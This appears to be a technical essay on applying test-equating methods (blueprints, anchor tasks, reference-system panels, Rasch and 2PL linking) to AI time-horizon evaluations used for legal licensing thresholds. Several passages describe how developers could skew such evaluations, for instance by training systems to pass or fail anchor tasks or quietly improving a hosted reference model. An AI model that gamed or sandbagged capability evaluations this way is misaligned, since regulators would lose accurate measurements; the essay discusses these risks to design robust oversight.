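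The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) repeats an old piece of advice from teachers of equating, that a candidate who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable test. When a legal threshold applies, the same advice applies to developers of strong systems, who hope for a low score.

A conversion table can't correct for a difference in measurement error between two versions. It can shift and stretch scores, but it must give every model with the same old score the same new score, so it can't separate a lucky result from a deserved one. Lord proved that exact equity, where it makes no difference which version a model takes, is possible only if both versions measure without any error or are so alike that they need no conversion.

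Psychometricians have responded by weakening the condition. First-order equity requires only that a test-taker's expected score be the same on both versions, and second-order equity also requires the variance to match. Wim van der Linden has instead proposed a separate conversion for each level of ability. His critics reply that people who took the same version would then be scored by different rules. An agency could hardly defend that in court, particularly since it would have to estimate a system's ability before choosing the rule for measuring it. Moses would use the separate conversions only to check how far a single conversion falls short, and treats all six conditions as aspirations. First-order equity is a realistic aim for a regulator, which would have to publish any difference in precision between the two versions along with the converted result.

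### Weaker kinds of link

In the early 1990s, Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn classified the alternatives to equating by how strict their requirements are and how strong a comparison they support. *Uncommon Measures* adapts their scheme.

| Kind of link | What the two tests have in common | What the link supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Specifications, difficulty, reliability, conditions and purpose | Using either score in place of the other |
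| Calibration | A general framework, but not length, detailed specifications or statistical properties | Reporting both on one scale, with unequal margins of error |
| Projection | A group of people who took both; the content may differ | Predicting one score from the other, in one direction only |
| Moderation | Neither specifications nor test-takers | Very general comparisons |

The name of the second kind, calibration, is confusing because it also means estimating the difficulty of questions or tasks, which is one way to build such a link. METR's two suites would fit this kind, since they cover the same broad fields but the new one has more long tasks and smaller errors. A regulator with two such suites can put both sets of results on one scale but can't promise that the choice of version made no difference.

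Congress asked for the study in November 1997, during an argument over whether the United States needed a new national test. According to the National Research Council's *Executive Summary* of the book, opponents thought that linking existing tests statistically might be enough. The committee concluded that it would not be. In four states whose mathematics tests researchers had linked to NAEP, an individual student's converted score had a 95% confidence interval of almost two standard deviations, and the conversions differed noticeably between school districts. These tests had different publishers and purposes, whereas a regulator writes both versions of its suite and can design them to be linked.

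In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight commercial reading tests under a million-dollar federal contract, using about 200,000 students to set national norms for one of them. The link was good, but the publishers had revised their tests by the time the results came out, so it was already obsolete. METR's new suite was nearly saturated within weeks of its release, so a regulator that began its linking study only after issuing a new version could easily find the link obsolete by the time the study was finished.

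In the other case, the administrators of NAEP's reading survey changed several details of their method in 1984. The 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Follow-up studies found a number of very small effects that added up to a substantial change, though none could have produced the drop alone. This is another reason for an agency to change its tasks and its software at different times.

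### A version that is harder on purpose

Equating corrects for accidental differences in difficulty between versions built to be alike, but a regulator that adds longer tasks to escape saturation deliberately makes the new version harder. The closest counterpart in education is vertical scaling, in which test publishers put the tests for successive school grades on one scale to report children's progress. The fifth-grade test is meant to be harder than the fourth-grade one, and the children who take it are mostly better, just as a new version of a suite will mainly be used to test stronger systems than the old one was. Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan, whose textbook is a standard work on equating, hold that vertically scaled scores are not interchangeable between levels.

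Vertical scaling can still give useful results, but they depend heavily on the method. Harris, a researcher at the testing company ACT, warns that different choices in building a vertical scale can produce different scales, and so different scores and decisions about pupils. Wendy Yen has compared the outcome to a ruler that folds or bends.

Many vertical scales from the 1980s shrank, meaning that the spread of scores narrowed from lower grades to higher ones, as if weak pupils were catching up with strong ones. This happened mostly with item response theory and not with other methods, and it could change how schools ranked on their pupils' gains. Nobody established the cause for certain, but possible causes include early estimation software and tests that measured several abilities at once. Later scales have generally not shrunk, but the choice of model still matters. The Rasch model gives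 less spread than a model that also estimates how sharply each question separates strong from weak pupils and how much guessing affects the answers. Estimating all grades together gives less spread than estimating each separately. If a regulator's scale shrank at the top, the strongest systems would have similar scores, and a developer could approach a distant legal threshold with little change in its score.

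The choice of questions shared by two grades' tests also affects the result. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, compared scales built on different sets of shared questions. Upper-grade questions tended to imply the most growth, but it was less certain that they worked the same way in both grades. The equivalent in an AI suite would be tasks near the top of the old range, which are the most informative about frontier systems. A regulator should expect its estimate of progress to depend on how many of these tasks it keeps.

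Sample size is another difficulty. *Effects of Vertical Scaling Methods on Linear Growth Estimation* (2012) found that adding test-takers gave the best return in reduced error at a sample of around 250. METR re-estimated only 14 systems. It can run each system several times to reduce the noise in that system's results, but this adds no new systems.

These technical choices depend on what growth means. Kolen and Brennan distinguish growth on the material taught in a particular grade from growth across the whole subject. If schools teach division in grades three and four, pupils in those grades will improve a great deal on a test full of division, while fifth- and sixth-graders will improve less. AI developers also concentrate on certain skills. If a regulator filled its new version with the kinds of coding task developers were currently training their systems on, measured horizons would grow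 faster than on a suite covering the whole field. Briggs and Peck (2015) argue that a vertical scale for schools depends on a coherent idea of what grows from one grade to the next. For time horizons, the usual answer is the ability to complete longer work, which assumes that long and short tasks draw on the same ability.

### Is a week-long task a longer version of a one-hour task?

The evidence that long and short tasks draw on the same abilities comes mostly from software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined nine existing benchmarks. On METR's tasks, competitive programming and a mathematics contest, the curve relating human completion time to success was about as steep for weak systems as for strong ones. If longer tasks required a separate ability, one might expect the curve to change shape as systems improved enough to attempt them.

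There is also a plausible mechanism, which METR credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. A long task may be a chain of steps, each of which has to succeed. If a system is equally likely to get through every hour's worth of work, its chance of completing a task of human time *t* is

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

where *h* is again the 50% horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon would then complete a four-hour task 25% of the time and an eight-hour task 6% of the time. On this account a week-long task demands nothing new, only fewer mistakes per hour.

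The formula treats a task as a uniform chain of steps and predicts a 50% horizon about three times the 80% horizon. For real systems the ratio is larger, because success falls more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. This is most likely because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that a question asking for ten simple additions, with credit only if all ten are right, is much harder to pass than a single addition but requires no more mathematical ability. They call this amalgamation and treat it as a reason why benchmarks underestimate systems. A developer could use this argument to claim that its system fails a harder suite because the tasks are long, not because it lacks the skill. This is a weak defence under a law about what a system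 can accomplish unaided, since a system that can't string easy steps together can't do a week's work either. But the argument does show that a regulator could easily make a suite harder by bundling small jobs, and that such bundles might measure something different from real projects.

The assumption that success depends on a single ability is least plausible for very long tasks. Someone working for a week has to set priorities, notice earlier mistakes, and often work out what the client wants. An hour-long task rarely requires much of this. Jo and Wilson describe a family of models from education in which a question requires several distinct skills and a person who lacks any one of them will normally fail. If week-long tasks are like that, a system's success depends on its weakest skill, and improving the others does not help. The skills can also improve separately. Zhou and colleagues rated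 more than 16,000 benchmark questions on 18 scales and compared 15 language models. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while reasoning improved in models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Most of the questions had short answers, so the results are only suggestive for agents doing projects.

METR found that in early 2025, AI time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. A week of ordinary office work involves a lot of clicking through programs, so a suite of week-long tasks might expose a weakness that one-hour coding tasks had avoided. In some fields, length doesn't predict difficulty. GPT-4o-mini answered questions about long stretches of video about as well as questions about short ones, and o1's success on freelance programming jobs was not significantly related to their price.

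For software tasks up to about a day long, a reasonable working assumption is that a single ability determines how well a system performs. There is too little evidence to say whether this holds for tasks of a week or more. A regulator could check by estimating each system's ability twice, once from the shorter tasks and once from the longer ones, and comparing the results. The check works only where systems pass some tasks and fail others in both groups, which favors increasing task length in small steps. Raising the longest task from 30 hours to 60 relies less on the assumption than jumping to a month.

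### The task blueprint

Examiners keep a test's content consistent between versions with a blueprint, which sets the share of questions that must come from each topic and format. The SAT, the ACT and the US law school admission test each use one blueprint for all their versions. When METR refreshed its task suite in January, it chose tasks using general principles rather than rigid criteria, and it later concluded that it needs to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

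The mix of tasks in a suite can determine whether a system needs a licence. Suppose a system has a 12-hour horizon on software tasks, a three-hour horizon on machine-learning research and a slope of 1 on both. If software makes up three quarters of the tasks at every length, the system's average success rate falls to one half at about 8 hours 40 minutes. If software makes up half, the rate falls to one half at six hours, and if a quarter, at a little over four. With a licensing threshold of eight hours, the system would need a licence on the first suite but not on the other two.

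A regulator's blueprint should fix the share of tasks from each field and of each type, such as building a program from scratch, repairing an existing one or running an experiment. The shares by length can't stay fixed, because the purpose of the refresh is to add long tasks. The blueprint can divide the suite into bands by how long tasks take humans, and require the same mix of fields and types in every band. When the regulator adds a band of tasks from 30 to 60 hours, it needs the same mix as the bands below it. This would be expensive, because each combination of field and type in the new band needs several tasks, and someone has to pay professionals to attempt them for a week at a time.

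Even if every version has the same shares of tasks by length, field and type, the choice of individual tasks can introduce bias. A regulator worried about saturation will be tempted to keep the candidates that the best current systems fail and discard the ones they pass. That would make the new version harder than the old one at every length, and measured horizons would fall even if the systems had not changed. It is safer to write more tasks than the blueprint requires, check them for faults, and draw the final set at random within each combination of length, field and type. The US Army did something similar in the First World War with the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for recruits, assigning questions to forms at random so that the forms would be about equally difficult.

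Random assignment also lets a regulator replace tasks and add longer ones in separate steps, which METR did together. Replacing leaked or faulty tasks with others from the same pool is close to the situation equating was designed for, and should change horizons very little. Adding a band of longer tasks is vertical scaling, and its results are sensitive to the method used. If the regulator replaces tasks first and measures the effect before adding longer ones, it can tell how much of any change in horizons comes from the longer tasks.

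A blueprint will eventually go out of date. A legislature may come to worry about a field that the first suite ignored, such as laboratory biology, or developers may automate a type of work so thoroughly that testing it is pointless. School test publishers can usually still put old and new editions on one scale when changes in teaching make them diverge, but they don't decide who may sell a product. When a regulator changes the share of tasks from each field or type of work, it changes which systems need a licence, so it should treat the new blueprint as a change to the legal threshold, with the same notice and right of appeal.

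## Choosing the tasks and systems that connect two versions

After settling what its scale measures, the regulator has to collect data that connect the old version of the task suite to the new one. In an example from Kolen (1988), the mean score on a 40-question test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, but the two years' students took different versions. The later students may have been better, the later version may have been easier, or both, and the averages aren't enough to tell which. A rise in AI systems' results after the task suite changes is just as ambiguous unless the two versions share some tasks or some of the same systems are tested on both.

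### How examiners collect the data

The most direct method is to have one group of people take both versions. Any systematic difference in their results comes from the versions, and a fairly small sample is enough. But people tire and learn from the first version, so careful researchers have half the group take the versions in reverse order. It is harder to persuade people to sit two full exams. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, doubt that the SAT could rely on this method for long even if it paid candidates.

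Examiners can instead give each version to a different random group, usually by handing out the versions alternately. The ACT uses this method, and the SAT has used it since its 2016 redesign. The method assumes little, because two large random groups will have nearly the same average ability, but it needs many more people for the same precision. It also reuses an old version, and some candidates may already have seen the questions.

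A testing programme that can't reuse old versions of a test gives different versions to different groups and includes a shared set of questions, the anchor, in both. If this year's group does better on the anchor, examiners credit it with more ability and attribute any remaining score difference to the versions' difficulty. The SAT began doing this in 1941. The method is cheap and keeps old questions secret, but it relies on anchor results predicting the rest of the test in the same way for both groups. Nobody can check this directly, because neither group took the other's version. Cook and Eignor consider this design probably the hardest to carry out well. They also warn that no equating method works properly when versions differ markedly in difficulty, as an AI suite's versions will whenever the regulator adds longer tasks.

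Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, tested these methods on 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two overlapping versions, applied 69 equating methods to the results of a limited sample of candidates, and compared the conversions with those based on everyone who sat the exam. They regard equating between random groups as largely solved, and the best method for groups of different ability as much less clear. But most methods performed similarly, and accuracy improved as expected with more candidates, more shared questions and more similar groups. With 100 candidates or fewer per version, methods based on the Rasch model were among the best. The study's smallest samples had 50 candidates per version, more than three times the number of systems METR re-estimated.

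### What changes when the test-takers are machines

The obvious way to connect two versions of a suite is to run the same group of AI systems on both. School examiners can rarely do this with students, but AI systems don't tire, and if each run has a clean environment, they remember nothing from the old suite when they attempt the new one. Dividing a dozen very different systems into two random groups makes little sense, since chance alone could put most of the strong ones in one group.

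Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used AI models as the link in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, with results from more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks of short questions. Estimating every question's difficulty at once was impractical, so they divided the questions into blocks of at least 100 and calibrated each block separately. No two blocks shared a question, but every model had answered every question, so the researchers could use the models to put all the blocks on one scale. A regulator could link two suites with no common tasks in the same way by running a set of reference systems on both.

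Relying only on systems to connect the two versions would be unwise, because developers withdraw them. A withdrawn system can't attempt new tasks, but its old results on anchor tasks, which are the same in both versions, are still valid. Once the regulator knows how hard those tasks are on the new scale, it can estimate the system's place on that scale without another run. METR's January comparison has no new figure for Claude Opus 4.1, but this method could have produced at least a rough one. Anchor tasks also save money, because one set of runs counts towards both versions.

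Systems and tasks also fail as links in different ways. A developer may change a model without renaming it, and an anchor task may leak into training data. If linking through the systems gives a different result from linking through the tasks, the regulator knows that at least one of the links has changed.

Running a system on both versions could expose the new tasks early, a security risk that exam programmes also face. To test a closed model, the regulator has to send the new tasks to the developer's servers, possibly months before the new version takes effect. The regulator therefore needs, at a minimum, a promise that the developer will retain no data, as METR already requires from companies that host open models.

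### How many anchor tasks, and which ones

The textbook rule, which Moses traces to William Angoff in 1971, is that an anchor should have at least 20 questions or 20% of the test. Cook and Eignor give only the percentage. For a suite of 230 tasks, the minimum could be 20 tasks or 46. METR's January revision left 102 tasks unchanged, which satisfies either reading.

The rule comes from exams with thousands of candidates. The SAT's makers typically had 2,500 to 3,000 people answer each question when they used item response theory to equate versions of the test. A regulator with only a dozen systems should therefore treat 46 tasks as a minimum. It should count families of tasks as well as single tasks, for the same reason that METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

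Examiners traditionally build the anchor as a minitest, a miniature of the whole test with the same content and the same spread of difficulty. Sinharay and Holland (2007), in *Is It Necessary to Make Anchor Tests Mini-Versions*, proposed the miditest as an alternative. It has the same average difficulty as the whole test but fewer very easy and very hard questions. Sinharay, Haberman and colleagues (2012), in *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating*, showed mathematically that, under several item response models, medium-difficulty questions give the highest correlation between the anchor and the whole test.

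Miditests have only a small practical advantage over minitests. In simulations, *Equating With Miditests Using IRT* (Fitzpatrick and Skorupski, 2016) found that miditests did about as well as minitests under most conditions. *Test Score Equating Using a Mini-Version Anchor and a Midi Anchor* found that the miditest did as well or better in a live SAT sitting. Other researchers later found no general gain in correlation and recommended keeping minitests. For a regulator, this suggests that an anchor doesn't need tasks of extreme difficulty just because the suite has them.

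These studies compared versions of similar difficulty, whereas an AI suite has to measure systems whose horizons range from minutes to a day. For such a suite, some spread in the difficulty of the anchor tasks helps. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues compared two ways of choosing anchor questions for AI benchmarks. The questions that separated strong from weak models most sharply clustered in a narrow range of difficulty, and using them as anchors predicted models' full scores substantially worse than using anchors spread over the whole range.

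Researchers agree more about content. Moses reports that the usual advice is still for the anchor tasks to mirror the content of the whole test. Suppose that between two versions AI systems improve by 1.5 logits on software tasks and 0.5 on machine-learning research, and that each field makes up half of the suite. The average improvement is 1 logit. If software makes up 80% of the anchor tasks, the anchor shows an improvement of 1.3 logits. A regulator that linked the versions through the anchor alone would overestimate the newer systems' ability by 0.3 logits, and would therefore overestimate the difficulty of the new tasks. At a slope of 1, it would overstate every new horizon by 35%.

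### Why easy anchors are nearly useless

The amount that a single run reveals about a system's ability, or about a task's difficulty, depends on how uncertain the outcome was. Statisticians measure this by Fisher information. Li and colleagues use the general formula, in which *p* is the probability of success and *p*′ the rate at which it rises with ability:

$$I = \frac{(p')^2}{p(1-p)}$$

In the Rasch model, *p*′ equals *p*(1 − *p*), so the formula reduces to

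$$I = p(1-p)$$

The standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information from separate runs. A standard error of 0.2 logits, which corresponds to about 22% of a horizon at slope 1, requires a total of 25.

| Success rate | Information per run | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.2 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

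A run at a task the system passes 99% of the time gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as a run at a task it passes half the time. If every system passes an anchor on every run, the statistical model can't estimate the anchor's difficulty, because any sufficiently low value fits the results. Li and colleagues discard questions that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that every system fails is equally useless.

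A system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has a 90% chance of success on tasks that take people 80 minutes and a 99% chance on tasks that take them about seven minutes. METR's 66 software atomic actions take people seconds, so they would be almost useless as anchors for such a system. A regulator could meet the 20% rule entirely with these tasks and have almost no link between the two versions at the frontier. The next table shows the information from one run for three invented systems, all with a slope of 1.

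| Human time of task | 1-hour horizon | 4-hour horizon | 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 hours | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 12 hours | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 48 hours | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

A run provides at least 64% of the maximum information when the system's success rate on the task is between 20% and 80%. At slope 1, this range covers tasks from a quarter of the system's horizon to four times that horizon. A regulator concerned with systems that have horizons of about 12 hours therefore wants most of its anchor tasks to be between 3 and 48 hours long.

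An old suite has few long tasks to use as anchors, since a shortage of them is usually why the regulator is replacing it. In January, METR could have drawn at most 14 anchors of eight hours or more from its original suite. It could draw at most 26 from its current suite without using the public RE-Bench problems, and none of those 26 is longer than 30 hours.

The regulator can prepare for this shortage by including more very long tasks in each version than it currently needs. Tasks that the best systems mostly fail this year will be good anchors next year. It can also try out tasks for the next version on every system it tests, without counting the results, much as school examiners include new questions in a live exam. Moses notes that experts usually advise against equating a new version from such trials alone, partly because a question may become easier or harder when its position and neighbours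 change. This objection mostly doesn't apply to AI tasks, because they run in separate environments. The regulator can try out a task before timing people on it, because the link depends only on which systems pass and fail.

### A frozen panel of reference systems

The safest reference systems are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. A regulator can store the parameters with the software and settings it used, and nobody can later withdraw or alter its copy. It can also keep new tasks private by running the model on its own computers. The model can't have memorised those tasks, because its training ended before they existed. If the stored model later does better on an anchor task, the cause must be the task, the software or chance.

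An open-weight panel is least informative on long tasks, which matter most for the law. Every system in METR's January comparison is closed. In Costa's audit of public records, 26 closed systems had a METR horizon and none of the 35 open-weight ones did, although his sample doesn't cover every system. If the best open-weight model in the panel has a four-hour horizon, it passes a 48-hour task about 8% of the time, and a run on that task gives less than a third of the maximum information. A frozen panel also falls further behind the newest systems every year.

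Open-weight models may also have different strengths from closed ones. They might do relatively well on short coding problems and badly on long projects, which would make a conversion based on them wrong for closed systems. Moses reports that some of the most serious problems in linking have arisen when testers worked out a conversion with one group and applied it to another. A regulator should estimate the link separately for the open and closed models in its panel and compare the results.

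The regulator therefore also needs closed reference systems, and has to secure them in advance. A licence could require the developer to keep the exact version that the regulator tested, including its settings, and to make it available for perhaps two refreshes of the task suite. The model wouldn't have to stay on sale or run continuously, since the regulator would need it only for a few weeks at a time. Depositing the parameters with the regulator would protect better against withdrawal, but it would also create another place from which someone could steal them.

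A developer that hosts a reference system has a reason to improve it quietly. If the system does better on the new version than its old result predicts, the new tasks look easier than they are, and every later system gets a lower horizon, including that developer's own next model. The regulator can remove most of this advantage by rerunning the reference system on both versions within the same few weeks, so that any improvement raises both results.

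Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a uniform conversion takes about 31 systems, which is more than most regulators can test, and Habba and colleagues also needed dozens of reference models for reliable results. But a regulator can choose systems whose horizons are far apart. In a straight-line fit, doubling the spread of the systems' log horizons improves the precision of the slope as much as quadrupling their number. Costa therefore recommends choosing systems from across the whole previous range and from different model families. The spread also has to include systems near the legal line, because otherwise distant ones will largely determine the slope, as the two GPT-4 versions did in his own fit.

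A small panel of systems also limits how the regulator can choose its anchor tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) studied how to pick a few questions that predict a model's score on a whole benchmark. Its method worked well with results from 30 models but struggled with very few, and a rival method based on item response theory needed many more. A regulator with a dozen systems would do better to exclude tasks that nearly all of them pass or nearly all fail, then draw anchors at random from the rest. It should estimate the link from fresh runs, since the results it used to choose the tasks may partly reflect luck.

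### The overlap run

The regulator runs the reference systems on both versions during an overlap period, while the old version still has legal force. It has to hold the scaffold and the token budget (the amount of text a model may process in one run) constant. Costa points to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which fixes both when it uses item response theory to compare models.

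A token budget that never limited runs on two-hour tasks may cut off many runs on 48-hour ones, making the new tasks look harder than they are. Each anchor should therefore keep its old budget, while new tasks get theirs from the same rule as before, such as a fixed number of tokens per hour of human time. Costa notes that scoring systems under a fixed budget can change their ranking, so the regulator should record how many failed runs used up their budget.

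If the scaffold is out of date, the regulator can first run the reference systems on the old tasks under both the old and the new scaffold, and then use the new scaffold for both the old and the new tasks. It should also keep the list of anchor tasks secret. Exam candidates who can tell which section is the anchor may not try as hard on it, and a developer that knew which tasks would carry over could train its systems to pass or fail them. For the same reason, the regulator should calculate the link from its reference systems alone and leave out any system whose licence depends on the result.

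### A design for a 230-task suite

Suppose the old version has 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the regulator wants a new version of the same size with tasks of up to 60 hours. The following design keeps 70 of the old tasks as anchors, about 30% of the suite.

| Human time | Old version | Anchors kept | New tasks | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 40 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
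| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 40 | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 50 | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| 4 to 12 hours | 60 | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| 12 to 30 hours | 40 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| 30 to 60 hours | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 230 | 70 | 160 | 230 |

Within each band, the anchors match the blueprint's mix of fields and types of work as closely as their number allows. The regulator could lose 24 of the 70 anchors to leaks or faults and still have the 46 that the 20% rule requires. Forty-four of the anchors are tasks of four hours or more, and the few short ones are there mainly to show whether the scale has stretched.

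If a reference system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1 attempts each anchor six times, the standard error of its ability from the anchors alone is about 0.12 logits, or 12% of its horizon. This calculation uses a typical length for each band, and the 44 long anchors supply 83% of the information. If the regulator had instead kept 46 anchors of half an hour each, the standard error would be 0.31 logits, or 36%. Both figures include only random variation between runs. As GPT-5's results showed, tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, so the true errors are larger, and adding a task improves the estimate more than adding runs on an existing one.

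The panel has 12 reference systems. Eight are open-weight models from different developers, two each with horizons of about 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours. The other four are closed systems with horizons of six, eight, ten and 12 hours. The two versions contain 390 different tasks in total. At six runs per task, each system needs 2,340 runs, 70% more than the 1,380 for a single version, and the whole panel needs about 28,000. Two of the systems then repeat all their runs to measure the noise between runs.

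The regulator can then compare the versions first on tasks of up to 30 hours, where anchors exist, and then with the longest band included. That band can have no anchors, so its place on the scale depends entirely on the reference systems. On a 45-hour task, the four closed systems provide about two thirds of the panel's information. The standard error of such a task's difficulty is about 0.44 logits with all 12 systems, and would be 0.75 if the developers had withdrawn the four closed ones.

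## Putting old and new tasks on one difficulty scale

After the overlap run, the regulator knows how many times each reference system passed each task. It now has to place the new tasks on the difficulty scale it already uses for the old ones. The methods for this come from testing programmes with thousands of candidates, and some are unreliable with only a dozen AI systems.

### Why two calibrations disagree

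Because the Rasch scale has no natural zero, calibration software must set one. It may set either the average task difficulty or the average system ability to zero. The same task therefore gets different difficulty values in two independent calibrations. *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (Stocking and Lord, 1982) describes this problem as common in linking tests.

The unit can differ too. The Rasch model fixes the unit by giving every task a slope of 1. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives each task its own slope *a*, which sets how sharply success rises with ability:

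$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Results on one 2PL scale convert to another through two numbers. *A* changes the unit and *B* moves the zero:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B \qquad b_{\text{old}} = A\,b_{\text{new}} + B \qquad a_{\text{old}} = \frac{a_{\text{new}}}{A}$$

The conversion does not change any predicted probability. A system of ability 1 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0 and slope 1. With *A* equal to 2 and *B* equal to 3, the ability becomes 5, the difficulty 3 and the slope 0.5. The exponent is still 1, so the chance is still 73%. We therefore cannot tell which set of numbers is right from one suite's data, however much we collect.

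The zero and unit of a difficulty scale usually depend on who took the test. Battauz (2015), in *equateIRT*, describes the usual method, which treats test-takers' abilities as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For AI, this sets the zero at the average ability of the systems in the panel and the unit at the standard deviation of their abilities. In the 12-system panel for the 230-task suite, a typical eight-hour task would have a difficulty of 1.05 (at slope 1). If developers withdrew the four closed systems, the remaining panel would be weaker and more uniform, and the same task would have a difficulty of 2.24. Under the Rasch model, only the zero would move, and the task's difficulty would rise from 1.13 to 1.73.

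Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a similar convention in *DualEval*. They fit a 2PL model to results from 18 frontier models and reset the average ability to zero after each step, which they say keeps abilities comparable across fits. This holds as long as the pool contains the same 18 models. Adding a nineteenth model two logits above the average would lower each of the other models' abilities by 0.11 logits.

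### Finding the link constant

Suppose a law sets a time-horizon threshold of 16 hours, and the regulator has replaced the first version of its task suite with a second. Six anchor tasks appear in both versions, which is far too few for real use but few enough to work through by hand. Their old difficulties come from the first version's calibration and their new ones from the overlap run. Both calibrations use the Rasch model and set zero at the average difficulty of their own tasks.

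| Anchor task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.45 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The anchors look easier on the new scale because the regulator compared them with a harder set of tasks. The link constant is the difference between the two means:

$$B = \bar{b}_{\text{old}} - \bar{b}_{\text{new}} = 0.70 - 0.10 = 0.60$$

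The average task in the new version is therefore 0.60 logits harder than the average task in the old one. Adding 0.60 to any ability or difficulty on the new scale converts it to the old scale, so a system that scores 1.45 on the new version has an ability of 2.05 on the old scale. The fourth anchor can be used to check this. The system is 1.45 − 0.4 = 1.05 logits above it on the new scale and 2.05 − 1.0 = 1.05 logits above it on the old scale, which gives a 74% chance of success either way. If the regulator compared 1.45 with the old difficulties without adding the constant, it would understate the system's odds of success on every task by 45%.

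This calculation is the Rasch case of a method called mean/mean. In a 2PL model the method also estimates the change of unit, from the average slopes of the anchors. Weeks (2010), in *plink*, gives the formulas:

$$A = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{new}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{old}}} \qquad B = \bar{b}_{\text{old}} - A\,\bar{b}_{\text{new}}$$

Mean/mean weights every anchor equally, however uncertain its difficulty estimate. The problem is worst when every reference system passes an anchor, because its estimated difficulty can then be extremely low. If the first anchor's estimate were −8 instead of −1.45, the new mean would fall to −0.99 and the link constant would rise from 0.60 to 1.69. The regulator can exclude such tasks when it chooses its anchors, or weight each anchor by the precision of its difficulty estimate. The 2PL version also needs reliable slopes, which a small panel can't supply.

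### Estimating the unit from the spread

The mean/sigma method estimates the change of unit from the spread of the anchors' difficulties, where *σ* is their standard deviation:

$$A = \frac{\sigma(b_{\text{old}})}{\sigma(b_{\text{new}})} \qquad B = \bar{b}_{\text{old}} - A\,\bar{b}_{\text{new}}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 1.12 on the old scale and 0.97 on the new one, so *A* is 1.16 and *B* is 0.58. The system at 1.45 on the new scale would then be at 2.26 on the old scale instead of 2.05, and its odds of completing any task would be 24% higher.

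Six anchors are too few to justify that adjustment. If they are a random sample of the tasks the regulator might have kept, a 95% interval for *A* runs from about 0.92 to 1.46, and those two values put the system at 1.94 or 2.67. The interval includes 1, the value that means no change of unit, and the two calibrations used the same model and fixed slope. Keeping a single constant of 0.60 is the more cautious choice.

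Weeks notes that mean/sigma ignores the slopes. It also depends heavily on the easiest and hardest anchors, because they contribute most to the standard deviation, and on a small panel their difficulties are usually the least certain. The formula works equally well with the abilities of common systems in place of the difficulties of common tasks. Li and colleagues linked their blocks of questions this way, but they had more than 3,000 models, so their standard deviations were much more stable than any a regulator's panel could produce.

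### Matching whole curves

A 2PL model estimates a task's slope and difficulty together, and an error in one can mask an error in the other. For example, if one calibration gives an anchor task a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3.0, and another gives it a slope of 0.8 and a difficulty of 3.6, the two predict success rates within a percentage point of each other for systems with abilities between −1 and 1.

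| Ability of system | Slope 1, difficulty 3.0 | Slope 0.8, difficulty 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.1% |

The calibrations describe the task's behavior in nearly the same way, but comparing their difficulty estimates gives a gap of 0.6 logits, as large as the link constant in the example.

Two methods avoid this problem by comparing the curves themselves. Haebara (1980) proposed choosing the *A* and *B* that bring each anchor's converted new curve as close as possible to its old one:

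$$Q(A,B) = \sum_m W_m \sum_j \left[P_j^{\text{old}}(\theta_m) - P_j^{\text{new}}(\theta_m)\right]^2$$

The *θ*ₘ are points along the ability scale, *W*ₘ is the weight of each point, and *j* runs over the anchors. Stocking and Lord's method adds up the anchors' curves first and compares the totals, meaning the number of anchors that a system of each ability should pass:

$$F(A,B) = \sum_m W_m \left[\sum_j P_j^{\text{old}}(\theta_m) - \sum_j P_j^{\text{new}}(\theta_m)\right]^2$$

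Under the Stocking-Lord criterion, changes in the difficulty of different anchors can cancel out. If one anchor has become half a logit harder and a similar one half a logit easier, the totals hardly change and the fit looks good. Haebara's criterion counts both changes, so it is more useful to a regulator that wants to know whether its anchors agree. Both criteria are much less sensitive than mean/mean to an implausible difficulty estimate such as −8, because they compare success probabilities, which can't differ by more than 1.

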